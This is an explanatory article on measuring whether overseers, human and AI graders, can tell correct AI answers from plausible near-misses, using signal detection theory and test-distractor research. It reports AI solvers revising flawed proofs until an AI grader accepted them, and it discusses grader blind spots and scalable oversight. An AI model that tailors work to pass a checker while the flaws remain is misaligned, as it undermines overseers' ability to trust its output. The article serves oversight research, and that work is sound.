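# Measuring whether overseers can tell correct AI answers from plausible near-misses

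## Near-misses, overseers and the two ways a judgement can be wrong

An overseer is a person or an AI model that judges whether an answer from an AI system is correct. AI overseers are called AI graders, or "LLM judges" in much of the technical literature. A near-miss is a wrong answer that resembles a correct one closely enough for some overseers to accept it. Researchers measuring how well an overseer tells the two apart can borrow from older fields. Educational testing has long dealt with distractors, the plausible wrong options in a multiple-choice question. Signal detection theory describes how people and instruments make yes-or-no judgements from uncertain evidence.

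One example of a near-miss comes from university mathematics. Take the functions x, x², x³ and so on, for x between 0 and 1. Each is continuous, meaning its graph has no jumps. As the power grows, the value shrinks toward 0 at every point below 1 but stays at 1 when x = 1, so the limit has a jump. Suppose an AI model, partway through a longer proof, writes that some continuous functions converge at every point and that their limit is therefore continuous. That step is invalid, but it would hold under a stronger condition, uniform convergence, in which the functions close in on the limit across the whole interval together. Every other line of the proof may be right. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026), a collection of AI-written university proofs marked by experts, gives this confusion as an example of the subtle but fatal gaps found in the proofs, and also calls such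 proofs near-misses.

### Who judges AI answers, and for what

Some verdicts are used directly in training. An AI grader decides which of two responses is better, and a training procedure then makes the model more likely to produce responses like the preferred one. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) describes this arrangement as increasingly common. If the preferred response is a near-miss, training pushes the model toward producing more near-misses.

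Overseers' verdicts are also used to score models. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing models, and when no computer can check the answers, a model's score is the share of its answers that an overseer accepted. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) point out in *Balanced Accuracy* that figures like these inform decisions about releasing a model. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes the extreme case, a grader that accepts every answer and so gives every model a perfect score.

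Overseers also review AI work before it is used, as when an engineer checks AI-written code before merging it or a mathematician referees an AI-written proof. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes this review as the bottleneck in mathematics, because models now produce papers much faster than anyone can referee them. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 AI-written manuscripts on unsolved problems, and within a day it withdrew three of them for errors, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The fault was a sign error, a plus in place of a minus or the reverse.

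### The four possible outcomes

To score an overseer, researchers need to know which answers were correct. The verdict they treat as true is called the gold label. It may come from experts, a mechanical check, or the way the researchers built the answer, for instance by putting a known error into sound work. Comparing the overseer's verdict with the gold label gives four possible outcomes.

| | Gold label: correct | Gold label: wrong |
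|---|---|---|
| Overseer accepts | Correct acceptance | False acceptance |
| Overseer rejects | False rejection | Correct rejection |

The false-acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers that the overseer accepts, and the false-rejection rate is the share of correct answers that it rejects. The denominator of each rate is the total of one column of the table, so neither rate depends directly on how many correct and wrong answers the study included. Many papers instead report the "true negative rate", which is one minus the false-acceptance rate, and the "true positive rate", which is one minus the false-rejection rate.

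*Beyond Case Law* (2026) has a table of this kind for questions about statute law, comparing an AI grader's marks on a model's answers with those of human raters. Both called the answer correct in 61.2% of cases and wrong in 27.1%. The grader rejected another 10.8% that people thought correct, and accepted 0.9% that people thought wrong. People therefore judged 72.0% of the answers correct, which makes the grader's false-rejection rate 10.8 out of 72.0, or 15%. Its false-acceptance rate was 0.9 out of 28.0, or about 3%. The grader was strict and sometimes rejected answers for being underspecified when nothing in them was false.

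The AI graders in *Beyond Consensus* (2025) erred the other way. They checked AI-written feedback on 366 faulty programs by high-school students. They accepted over 96% of the valid outputs, but also over 75% of the invalid ones.

Which mistake is worse depends on the use. A false rejection may discard a good proof or waste an hour of an engineer's time, while a false acceptance puts a faulty proof or program into use. An overseer can usually make fewer mistakes of one kind by accepting more of the other, which it does by changing its threshold, the amount of doubt it needs before rejecting. Liu therefore sets a proof checker the goal of rejecting as many invalid proofs as possible while keeping its false-rejection rate under a small fixed limit.

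### Why accuracy misleads

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the gold label. Suppose a model produces 1,000 answers, of which 900 are correct, and an overseer accepts 95% of the correct answers and 60% of the wrong ones. The middle column below gives the counts. The last column shows the counts at the same two acceptance rates when only 100 answers are correct and 900 are wrong.

| | 900 correct, 100 wrong | 100 correct, 900 wrong |
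|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 855 | 95 |
| Correct answers rejected | 45 | 5 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 60 | 540 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 40 | 360 |
| Accuracy | 89.5% | 45.5% |
| Share of accepted answers that are wrong | 6.6% | 85.0% |

When most answers are correct, the overseer reaches 89.5% accuracy, slightly below the 90% that someone would reach by accepting every answer unread. It also misses 60 of the 100 errors, which can't be seen from the accuracy figure alone. When most answers are wrong, 540 of the 635 it accepts are wrong, about 85%, so even an approved answer is probably an error.

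The second mix is plausible. A model that makes many attempts at hard problems will mostly fail, and its overseer has to pick out a few good attempts from many bad ones. Holding the two rates fixed is, if anything, optimistic, since errors are probably harder to see in harder problems.

Collot and colleagues report a real case of the same problem. Two candidate graders looked for safety violations in 1,000 responses, 83 of which contained one. The first grader missed 20 violations and the second missed 36, but the second was more accurate, at 90% against 85%, because it raised fewer false alarms. Both were less accurate than a grader that flagged nothing, which would have scored 91.7%.

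A benchmark score can also look right when many of the judgements behind it are wrong. In QEDBENCH, the experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. Of the seven AI graders, DeepSeek-V3 came closest to that figure, passing 72.2%. Yet it accepted 39.6% of the flawed proofs and rejected 12.3% of the sound ones. These two kinds of mistake largely cancelled out in the total, so the similar pass rates don't show that its verdict on a particular proof is reliable.

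### Discrimination, agreement and confidence

Discrimination is how well an overseer separates correct answers from wrong ones, regardless of how lenient it is. An overseer that accepts 60% of wrong answers and 60% of correct ones has no discrimination, because its verdicts carry no information about which answers are correct. A lenient overseer and a strict one may discriminate equally well and differ only in their threshold for accepting an answer. Signal detection theory uses d′ ("d-prime") to measure discrimination separately from that threshold.

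Agreement between overseers doesn't show that they are right, because they can make the same mistake. Hossain and colleagues asked three leading AI graders from different companies which of two responses was better. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. In a panel of ten weaker graders, errors overlapped so much that the ten gave about as much statistical information as 3.5 independent ones. A grader can also be consistent with itself and still be wrong. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a study of two small AI graders whose results were highly repeatable but tracked a human panel's only weakly.

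Liu reports that twelve rounds of checks by leading AI models found no error in an early draft of a proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a problem in number theory open for more than 55 years. A separate checking program, which Liu helped to develop, then found one. If the checkers share a blind spot, a twelfth clean report adds very little to the evidence from the first.

Confidence, meaning how sure an overseer is of its verdict, can mislead in a similar way. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) describes an earlier OpenAI proof attempt that seemed likely to be correct until criticism from experts forced a reassessment. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had three evaluators rate chatbot answers over three rounds. As the tasks grew denser, the evaluators relied more on fluency and structure and let well-formed errors pass.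 This finding is only suggestive, because the evaluators were members of the research team and the tasks changed between rounds. Confidence is informative when it is higher for correct answers than for wrong ones, and that has to be measured.

### Why near-misses matter more than obvious errors

Almost any overseer catches obvious errors, such as an answer to the wrong question or a proof that stops halfway. The errors that get through are mostly near-misses, and the share of errors that are near-misses can change even when the overseer doesn't. Suppose an overseer accepts 5% of obvious errors and 70% of near-misses. If 100 wrong answers include 80 obvious errors and 20 near-misses, it accepts 4 of the obvious errors and 14 of the near-misses, a false-acceptance rate of 18%. If a better model writes the answers, and 20 of the 100 errors are obvious and 80 are near-misses, the same overseer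 accepts 57%. A published false-acceptance rate therefore depends on the wrong answers used to measure it, and a test full of obvious errors will make an overseer look better than it would on near-misses.

Whether an answer is a near-miss also depends on what the overseer has available. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) tested an AI grader that matched final answers against a key. The grader rejected all 36 whole-number test answers that were off by one, and its only three mistakes were on empty answers. Without the key, the same off-by-one answer could be very hard to catch at the end of a page of tidy algebra.

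Repeated checking can make matters worse when the model revises its work to suit the checker. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) describes AI solvers that revised competition proofs in response to an AI grader's comments, in some cases until the grader almost fully accepted a deeply flawed solution. The researchers suspect that the back-and-forth caused this, which is plausible because each revision addresses the grader's objections, while flaws the grader never noticed remain. Accepted errors also spread when later work builds on them. Liu warns that in systems where many AI agents share a store of proved lemmas, a weak checker lets false lemmas pile up until they ruin the whole run.

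A grader may identify a flaw and still penalise it too little. One AI grader in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) marked a proof's opening definition as incorrect, noted that two later steps relied on it, and still gave both steps partial credit.

### Where the gold label comes from

None of these rates can be measured without gold labels, and good labels take a lot of expert time. Gonzalez and colleagues recruited 48 evaluators with doctoral-level training, matched them to problems in their own fields and assigned two to each problem where possible, with a third to settle disagreements. Marking some 1,300 proofs took more than 1,000 hours. An answer key can replace some of that expertise. The raters in *Beyond Case Law* had the official answer and the relevant legal texts, and they agreed closely with one another without needing legal training.

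Experts make mistakes too. Castillo-Ramirez (2026), in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, used AI to check a few dozen published papers. The AI flagged mistakes in five, and all five were real, including one in a 2023 paper that Castillo-Ramirez co-authored. Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies each step of a proof, removes most doubt about the logic, but it cannot check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a case in which 34 of 71 Lean tasks passed through a shortcut in a definition rather than a real proof.

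A bad gold label adds noise and can also make a study record an overseer's correct judgement as an error. Liu reports that the checking program from the Manin case found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints that the company's internal review had missed. Experts confirmed the mistakes, though the main conclusions still held after revision. A study that used the internal review as its gold label would have counted those eleven catches as false rejections.

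The difficulty is greatest when the overseer knows less than the task demands, because the gold label must then come from someone who knows more. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) defines scalable oversight as the problem of supervising AI systems that may outperform their supervisors on most of the skills a task requires. Proposed methods include debate between AI models and having models criticise their own work, but *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a leading AI company using such a method in production. To study the problem while human specialists can still supply the gold labels, Anthropic chose tasks on which specialists succeed and unaided non-specialists fail, a design known as sandwiching.

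## How testing research designs and analyses plausible wrong answers

Test developers call the correct option in a multiple-choice question the key and the wrong options distractors. A good distractor attracts people who lack the knowledge the question tests, and few of those who have it. A near-miss in a test of overseers serves much the same purpose, so a useful starting point is how developers write distractors and check afterwards whether they worked.

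### Writing a distractor

The guidance for question writers is fairly settled. *A Review of Multiple-Choice Item-Writing Guidelines for Classroom Assessment* (Haladyna, Downing and Rodriguez, 2002) checked 31 rules against 27 textbooks and 27 research studies and reviews. According to the University of New Mexico's summary of these rules, *Rules for Multiple Choice Items*, distractors should come from common student errors, and all the options should match in content and grammar and be roughly the same length.

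The matching matters because people can otherwise find the key without knowing the subject. Question writers who want the key to be exactly true tend to add qualifications to it, which is why the University of Minnesota's *How to Write Test Questions* warns against over-qualifying it. A checklist in *Technical flaws in multiple-choice questions in the access exam to medical specialties* lists as flaws a key that is longer or more complete than the other options and a key that shares the most elements with them. If the options are "aspirin daily", "aspirin weekly" and "paracetamol daily", the best guess is "aspirin daily". Likewise, if the wrong proofs in a test are all a little shorter or clumsier than the right ones, an overseer can score well without following the mathematics.

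Concept inventories, which are tests of basic concepts, make the fullest use of common errors because their distractors come from research into what students believe. The best known is the *Force Concept Inventory* (Hestenes, Wells and Swackhamer, 1992), a physics test built around students' commonsense beliefs about motion, most of which conflict with Newton's laws. One question asks which forces act on a ball travelling round a circular track, and three of the distractors include a nonexistent force in the direction of motion. According to *A multidimensional Bayesian IRT method for discovering misconceptions from concept test data* (Segado, Adair and colleagues, 2025), college teachers expected their students to do very well on the test. The students averaged just over 40% before a course in mechanics and 55% after it.

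Segado and colleagues also analysed the answers of about 10,000 students and found that those who chose the false force on the ball tended to choose a similar false force in a question about a boy on a swing. This suggests a consistent belief, since guesses wouldn't be correlated across questions. Similarly, an overseer who believes that a limit of continuous functions is always continuous will probably accept every proof that relies on it, however different the proofs look.

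To find misconceptions for a school science test, Horizon Research searched the literature. It also gave students open-ended tasks and interviewed them, partly because there was little research on topics such as plate tectonics. Similarly, test developers can collect near-misses by letting an AI model answer questions freely and recording its mistakes. They can also control how wrong each distractor is. *Same Test, Better Scores* describes puzzles in which three rules govern a series of figures, so a distractor that obeys two rules is less wrong than one that obeys only one.

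### From choice shares to choice curves

The simplest check on a distractor is the share of test-takers who choose it. Under a common rule, a distractor is "non-functioning" if fewer than 5% choose it, and the developer should replace or remove it.

The rule is hard on easy questions. If 92% of people answer correctly, only 8% are left for the distractors, so at most one of them can reach 5%. Pan and Jiang (2022), in *Examining distractor qualities of pediatrics subject tests from a national assessment*, therefore also applied a threshold that moves with the difficulty of the question:

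minimum share = 0.1 × (1 − share who answered correctly)

A distractor then has to attract at least a tenth of the wrong answers. For the question that 92% answer correctly, this is 0.8% of all test-takers. For a question that 40% answer correctly, it is 6%, which is stricter than the usual rule.

A popular distractor isn't necessarily a good one, so developers next check who chose it. They usually correlate choosing the distractor with total test score, which serves as a measure of ability. The correlation should be negative, because weaker test-takers should choose the distractor more often. A rougher method compares the share of the top 27% of scorers who chose it with the share of the bottom 27% who did.

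This correlation can mislead on hard questions. Suppose weak students mostly choose option B, average students choose C, and only a few of the best choose the correct answer. The students who chose C may then have above-average scores, making the correlation positive even though C works as intended. To avoid this problem, Pan and Jiang used a measure from earlier research that compares students who chose a distractor only with those who chose the correct answer. In their data from 44,332 medical students in China, about a third of the 19 questions met the recommended standard on this measure.

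A single correlation also doesn't show the shape of the relationship. To see it, developers sort test-takers into groups by total score and plot the share of each group that chose each option. In these plots, called choice curves or trace lines, the line for the correct answer should rise with ability and the lines for the distractors should fall. On five of Pan and Jiang's questions, the lines were nearly flat because strong and weak students chose each option at almost the same rate.

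### The nominal response model

The psychometrician R. Darrell Bock turned these curves into a formula, the nominal response model. For a test-taker with ability θ, the probability of choosing option i is

P(i | θ) = exp(aᵢθ + bᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(aⱼθ + bⱼ)

where the sum runs over all the options in the question. By convention the average test-taker has θ = 0, and one unit of θ is one standard deviation. The intercept b reflects how attractive an option is to the average test-taker. The slope a reflects how its appeal changes with ability, compared with the other options. Only the comparison matters: adding the same number to every slope in a question leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

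An invented question has a key (a = 2, b = 0), a near-miss (a = 1, b = 1) and a crude error (a = 0, b = 0). At θ = 0 the three exponentials are 1, 2.72 and 1, so the probability of choosing the near-miss is 2.72/4.72, or 58%.

| Ability θ | Key | Near-miss | Crude error |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1% | 27% | 72% |
| 0 | 21% | 58% | 21% |
| 2 | 72% | 27% | 1% |

The weakest and the strongest test-takers choose the near-miss equally often, so a comparison of top and bottom scorers would class it as a failure. Yet it misleads more than half of the people in the middle, who know enough to avoid the crude error but not enough to find the correct answer. Segado and colleagues point out that curves with a peak like this are common in real test data.

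Developers can also use the slopes to rank wrong answers by how closely choosing them goes with high ability. Smith, Louis and colleagues (2019) did this in *Quantitatively ranking incorrect responses to multiple-choice questions using item response theory*, using 12,388 sets of answers to another physics concept test and assuming that students who get most questions right also make better mistakes on the rest. On one question, 27% chose the correct answer and 52% chose the same wrong answer, but only 3% chose the wrong answer with the highest slope. How many people choose a wrong answer is therefore a poor guide to how nearly right it is.

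Smith and colleagues also had a problem with the model, which linked the *correct* answer to low ability on some questions. They worked around this by first estimating each student's chance of answering correctly, then applying Bock's formula to only the wrong options. The answer key followed ordinary Newtonian mechanics, so a reversed slope like this evidently doesn't prove that a key is wrong.

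Models of this kind need a lot of data. Smith and colleagues had 722 parameters to estimate, and they cite a rule of thumb of at least ten sets of answers for each. Diener, Frick and Kriek (2026), in *Determining the degree of randomness in multiple-choice question distractors*, offer a method for a single class. It uses entropy, a measure of how evenly choices spread over the options:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

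Here pᵢ is the share of the class that chose distractor i. Suppose 16 students in a class of 20 answer wrongly. If all 16 choose the same distractor, H is 0.26. If four students choose each of four distractors, H is 1.86, the highest value possible with that many wrong answers. A low value points to a shared misconception, and a high value points to guessing. In the questions on a standard mechanics test where wrong answers were most concentrated, most of those answers matched a misconception that other researchers had documented through interviews.

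Researchers could similarly ask overseers who reject a correct proof where they think the error is. If they all point to the same line, that line is probably either misleading or actually wrong. If they point to different lines, they are probably guessing.

### Plausible and proper questions

Some tests are meant to identify which skills a person has, rather than rank people on one scale. Each wrong option in these tests should correspond to a particular set of skills. Chiu, Köhn and Wang (2026) propose two criteria for questions of this kind in *Plausible and Proper Multiple-Choice Items for Diagnostic Classification*. They call a question plausible if every wrong option helps to sort people into groups, which is narrower than the everyday meaning.

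Their example asks for the sample variance of 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12. The mean is 8, the squared deviations from it add up to 40, and dividing by one less than the number of values gives 40/4 = 10. The distractors are 8, 12.5 and √10:

- Someone who sums the squared deviations correctly but divides by 5 gets 8.
- The answer 12.5 is for people who know to divide by 4 but get the sum wrong.
- √10 is the standard deviation. To reach it, a person needs both of the skills behind the correct answer and must also know how variance and standard deviation are related.

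Anyone with all three skills should answer 10, so in the model no group of test-takers has √10 as its expected answer. That option is therefore redundant, and removing it makes the question plausible.

This rule makes sense for diagnosing skills, but applying it directly to near-misses would be a mistake. A person who has all three skills may well choose √10 if they read the question too quickly. An overseer can make the same slip, so a test of overseers should include errors that people who know the subject miss when they aren't paying enough attention.

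A question is proper if each set of skills leads to only one expected answer. Chiu and colleagues illustrate this with 3⅜ − 2⅚, which equals 13/24. People who can't find a common denominator may subtract the numerators and the denominators separately. If they handle whole numbers and fractions separately, they get 2. If they first convert both numbers to improper fractions, they get (27 − 17)/(8 − 6) = 5. A student who knows both procedures but can't find a common denominator could choose either answer, so a tester can't infer that student's skills from either one. Adding 3 as an option solves this, because such a student would get 3 by using both procedures together.

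In simulations, questions that broke these rules made the diagnosis less accurate. When 10 of 30 questions had a redundant distractor, the researchers' preferred method correctly identified the skills of roughly 67% of simulated students, down from 79%. When all ten questions in a short test were improper, the share fell from about 96% to 13%, although that simulation included only the kind of student the ambiguity affected. Near-misses with two flaws create a related ambiguity, since a rejection doesn't show which flaw the overseer noticed.

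### How often expert-written distractors fail

Distractors often fail even when experts write them. Tarrant, Ware and Mohammed (2009), in *An assessment of functioning and non-functioning distractors in multiple-choice questions*, examined 514 questions that nursing teachers at a Hong Kong university had written for their own exams. Each question had three distractors. They counted a distractor as functioning if at least 5% of students chose it and the lowest-scoring 27% chose it more often than the highest-scoring 27%. Only 52.2% of the 1,542 distractors functioned, and no student chose 10.2% of the total. All three distractors functioned in 13.8% of the questions, and none did in 12.3%.

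The most common fault was that too few students chose a distractor. Of the 1,001 distractors that at least 5% of students chose, 196, or about one in five, had a different fault, which was that they attracted strong students at least as often as weak ones. Some of this is probably chance, because the tests had between 73 and 146 students each, so the top and bottom groups contained only about 20 to 40 people.

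National exams also contain many distractors that few candidates choose. Rogausch, Hofer and Krebs (2010), in *Rarely selected distractors in high stakes medical multiple-choice examinations and their recognition*, looked at 737 questions from the Swiss federal medical exams, which more than 600 candidates took each year. Of the 2,948 distractors, 68.3% each attracted fewer than 5% of candidates. Rogausch and colleagues argue that 1% is a fairer cutoff for deciding whether a distractor functions in a well-prepared group, where usually no more than 5% of candidates fail. By that standard, 31.5% of the distractors didn't function. They also found that candidates who chose the rare distractors tended to have lower scores than those who chose the more popular ones, so a rarely chosen distractor can still help identify weaker candidates.

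Rogausch and colleagues tested whether experts could spot weak distractors in advance. They showed 37 experienced clinicians questions with the correct answer marked and asked which option candidates would most easily recognise as wrong. On questions where one or two of the four distractors had attracted under 1% of candidates, the clinicians on average picked one of these 52% of the time. Random picks would have done so between 25% and 50% of the time, so individual judgement added little. The group's most common choice was one of these distractors 64% of the time. Researchers who write near-misses should expect to misjudge them about as badly, and would do well to test them on real overseers before relying on them.

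Having an AI model write the distractors may not help. *AI-augmented versus expert-authored multiple-choice questions* (Anschuetz, Stricker and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Swiss specialist exam that included 12 questions drafted by GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and revised by experts. Candidates answered 84.7% of these correctly, compared with 73.5% of new questions written by experts, and more of the AI-drafted questions had no functioning distractor. The sample is small, and newer models may well do better.

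### Treating near-misses as test items

Researchers can apply these methods to oversight by treating each near-miss as a test item, each overseer as a test-taker, and accepting the near-miss as choosing a distractor. They have many overseers judge the same answers, score each overseer against the gold labels, and compare how often weak and strong overseers accepted each near-miss. The score should leave out the near-miss under study, because otherwise accepting it would in itself make an overseer look weaker.

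The score also has to include correct answers, because an overseer that rejects everything gets full marks on a set made up entirely of near-misses. Averaging an overseer's accuracy on correct answers with its accuracy on wrong ones gives that overseer only 50%. This correction is rough, and statistical models can separate skill from leniency more thoroughly.

Here are three invented near-misses:

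| Near-miss | Weak overseers who accept it | Strong overseers who accept it | Difference (strong minus weak) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 20% | −40 points |
| B | 3% | 3% | 0 points |
| C | 30% | 55% | +25 points |

Near-miss A is useful because whether an overseer accepts it is a good predictor of how well that overseer will judge the other answers, just as a good distractor separates strong students from weak ones. Test theory calls this property of the near-miss item discrimination. It differs from the usual sense of discrimination in this subject, which is an overseer's ability to tell correct answers from near-misses.

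Near-miss B is useless for comparing overseers because nearly everyone rejects it. Like any obvious error, it also lowers their average false-acceptance rate, which makes them look better. Such errors are worth keeping only if the AI model makes them as often as they appear in the test and the researchers want to estimate how many of the model's errors overseers accept.

A near-miss that 95% of both groups accept would also fail to separate them, and a test developer would probably drop it from an exam. For oversight, it may be the most important item in the set, because even the best available overseers miss the error. Item discrimination is therefore useful for choosing near-misses that rank overseers well, but poor at identifying which near-misses are dangerous.

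The researchers should suspect that the gold label for near-miss C is wrong. In the table, strong overseers accept this answer more often than weak ones, as we would expect if it were correct. The sensible next step is to ask some of the strong overseers why they accepted it, then have new experts check it without telling them the original label.

The label may still be right. Strong overseers may fill in a missing step from their own knowledge without noticing it's missing, while weak ones reject the answer because they can't follow it. The result could also be due to chance. With 20 overseers in each group, about one in twenty near-misses on which the groups don't really differ would show a gap of 25 points in the wrong direction. With 100 in each group, such a gap would be very unlikely. About one in five of the reasonably popular distractors in the Hong Kong exams attracted strong students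 at least as often as weak ones, so a pattern like C's is a reason to recheck the label but not to reverse it automatically.

### Where the transfer fails

Test-takers compare options, while overseers usually judge a single answer. A test-taker who sees both 10 and √10 has a strong hint to think about the difference between variance and standard deviation, but an overseer who sees only √10 at the end of a neat calculation doesn't get that hint. The share of students who choose a distractor therefore poorly predicts how many overseers would accept the same error on its own. It may be a better predictor for AI graders that choose between two responses, as many do in training.

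Judging one answer at a time also brings in the overseer's threshold. A cautious student still has to choose an option, and caution doesn't favour any particular one. A cautious overseer can reject everything. Bock's model has no separate term for this. With only two options, accept and reject, it reduces to

P(accept | θ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(aθ + b)))

where a and b are now the differences between the two options' slopes and intercepts. The intercept mixes the appeal of the near-miss with the general leniency of the overseers. This curve can also only rise or fall with ability, so the model can't represent a near-miss that mainly catches overseers of middling skill.

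Another difference is that AI errors change from one model to the next, while exam distractors stay the same. Exam boards keep banks of old questions and know how past candidates answered them. Most of the questions in the exam that Anschuetz and colleagues studied came from such a bank. A near-miss collected from one AI model may be typical of that model but rare in its successor. After the model changes, a set of near-misses can still rank overseers reasonably well, but the average false-acceptance rate measured on them no longer applies. The misconceptions behind human distractors also may not match the errors that AI models make or overlook.

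Studies also usually have too few overseers. Tarrant and colleagues note that choice curves typically require 200 or more test-takers. QEDBENCH, the collection of university proofs, had only seven AI graders, and a correlation across seven graders between accepting one proof and total score means very little. Researchers could add graders by running more models or varying their instructions, but graders built on the same model will tend to share errors.

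The most basic difficulty is that ranking overseers by total score assumes the labels are correct. One wrong label among a hundred does little harm to the ranking, and a pattern like near-miss C's may expose it. Wrong labels that share a cause are harder to find. If the experts who labelled 100 answers shared a misconception that made five labels wrong, an overseer who judged every answer correctly would score 95. An overseer who shared the misconception and made two other mistakes would score 98 and look stronger. The "strong" overseers would then agree with the five wrong labels, so the check would not flag them. This is seldom a serious problem in school exams, because the examiners know much more than the students, but it becomes one when the AI answers are at or beyond the limit of what the labelling experts understand.

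## Statistical models that separate an overseer's skill from leniency

An overseer's false-acceptance rate depends on both how well it tells correct answers from wrong ones (its discrimination) and how much evidence it needs before accepting an answer (its threshold). Averaging its accuracy on correct and wrong answers separates the two only roughly. Signal detection theory, which took its modern form in the early 1950s, separates them by explicitly modeling the evidence behind each verdict. Models from test theory can separate them too, and they also allow some answers to be harder to judge than others.

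### Two overlapping distributions of evidence

Suppose an overseer reads an answer and forms an impression, x, of how right it looks. Correct answers have a higher x on average, but some look clumsy and some wrong answers look convincing, so the two groups' x values overlap. A near-miss is a wrong answer with a high x. The overseer accepts an answer when x is above a threshold, k.

In the simplest version both groups follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with the same spread. We can choose the scale so that wrong answers have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Correct answers then have a mean of d′, the distance between the two groups. Let F be the false-acceptance rate and H the share of correct answers that the overseer accepts. Then

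F = Φ(−k) and H = Φ(d′ − k)

where Φ(u) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below u. The inverse function, z, turns a share back into a distance: z(0.16) is about −1, z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Applying it to both rates gives z(F) = −k and z(H) = d′ − k. Subtracting one from the other removes the threshold:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The usual measure of leniency, c, is the distance from the midpoint between the two groups to the threshold:

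c = k − d′/2 = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

*Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives an example in which d′ is 2 and the threshold is at 0.5. An overseer with these values would accept 93.3% of correct answers and 30.9% of wrong ones. Its c is −0.5, a bias of half a standard deviation toward acceptance.

Some authors leave out the minus sign in the formula for c, which swaps the meanings of positive and negative values. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, describes lenient judges as having a negative c but prints the formula without the minus sign. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), which uses d′ and c to measure how explanations affect AI graders, starts from rejection rates instead but ends up with the same sign convention as here. It is safest to check whether a negative c means leniency or strictness before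 comparing studies.

Separating an overseer's skill from leniency helps in deciding what to fix. Stanislaw and Todorov describe factory inspectors who find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. This is usually because their threshold for calling an item faulty has changed, so remedies meant to restore their ability to see faults would fail. Similarly, more training in the subject may do little for an overseer who can tell correct answers from near-misses but accepts answers too readily.

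### Equal accuracy with unequal discrimination

Here are two invented overseers, each of whom judges equal numbers of correct and wrong answers:

| | Overseer A | Overseer B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 80% | 98% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 20% | 38% |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| d′ | 1.68 | 2.36 |
| c | 0 | −0.87 |

B is better than A at telling correct answers from wrong ones, but B's lenient threshold makes this hard to see. If B were strict enough to accept only 80% of correct answers, as A does, B would accept about 6% of wrong ones, compared with A's 20%. With a threshold at the midpoint, B's accuracy would be 88%. Instructions alone might get B to that threshold, but they couldn't improve A's accuracy in the same way because A's threshold is already optimal.

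Two people can discriminate equally well and still differ in accuracy. Wixted compares one person who accepts 84% of the right items and 16% of the wrong ones with another who accepts 98% and 50%. The first is 84% accurate and the second 74%, yet both have a d′, the measure of discrimination, of about 2.

The same calculation works for published rates. These are three of the AI graders described earlier:

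| AI grader | Correct accepted | Wrong accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statute-law grader in *Beyond Case Law* | 85% | 3% | 2.9 | +0.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 in QEDBENCH | 87.7% | 39.6% | 1.4 | −0.45 |
| Graders of programming feedback in *Beyond Consensus* | 96% | 75% | 1.1 | −1.2 |

The feedback graders are extremely lenient, but their discrimination is also weak, so making them stricter would make them reject many of the valid outputs they now accept. The table is not a ranking of the graders, because each d′ depends on how convincing the wrong answers in that study were.

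Collot and colleagues compared two safety graders. The less accurate grader has a d′ of about 1.8, and the more accurate one, which had the more lenient threshold, has a d′ of about 1.6.

The best threshold depends on the mix of answers and on the cost of each mistake. Let

β = (share of answers that are wrong × cost of a false acceptance) / (share that are correct × cost of a false rejection)

In the equal-spread model, the threshold that minimizes expected loss is c = ln(β)/d′. Suppose d′ is 1.5, half the answers are wrong, and a false acceptance causes five times the loss of a false rejection, so β is 5. The best c is then 1.07, at which the overseer accepts 3% of wrong answers and rejects 63% of correct ones. An overseer with modest discrimination can therefore be right to reject many correct answers.

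People also move their thresholds without being told to. In *You shall not pass*, an experiment on spotting fake IDs, participants who rarely saw a mismatched ID became more willing to accept one, but the researchers found no effect on d′. An overseer tested on a set where half the answers are wrong may therefore be more lenient in real work, where errors are rarer. Thresholds can also differ with expertise. *A guide to measuring expert performance in forensic pattern matching* reports that fingerprint experts tended to call two prints "different", while novices tended to call them "same". Comparing only how many true matches each group found would make the experts look worse than they are.

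### The ROC curve and the area under it

The rates F and H describe an overseer at one threshold. Plotting H (vertical axis) against F (horizontal axis) as the threshold moves from very strict to very lenient gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which runs from rejecting everything to accepting everything. An overseer with no discrimination stays on the diagonal, where F and H are equal. The better the discrimination, the further the curve bows toward the top left corner.

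The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer looks more correct to the overseer than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 for an overseer who cannot tell correct answers from wrong ones and 1 for an overseer who separates them perfectly. Of the invented overseers above, A has an AUC of 0.88 and B has an AUC of 0.95.

Researchers can draw the ROC curve by asking an overseer for ratings instead of persuading it to change its threshold. If the overseer scores answers from 1 to 5, researchers first count every score of 2 or more as an acceptance, then every score of 3 or more, and so on, which gives four points. Stanislaw and Todorov point out that joining the points with straight lines slightly underestimates the area under the curve. A coarse scale therefore makes an overseer look a little less skilled than it is.

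AUC doesn't require normal distributions, and Wixted considers it often more robust for applied work. But it also averages over thresholds nobody would use. If a proof checker must reject no more than 2% of sound proofs, only a small part of the ROC curve is relevant, and a checker with a larger total area may perform worse there.

### Judging one answer or comparing two

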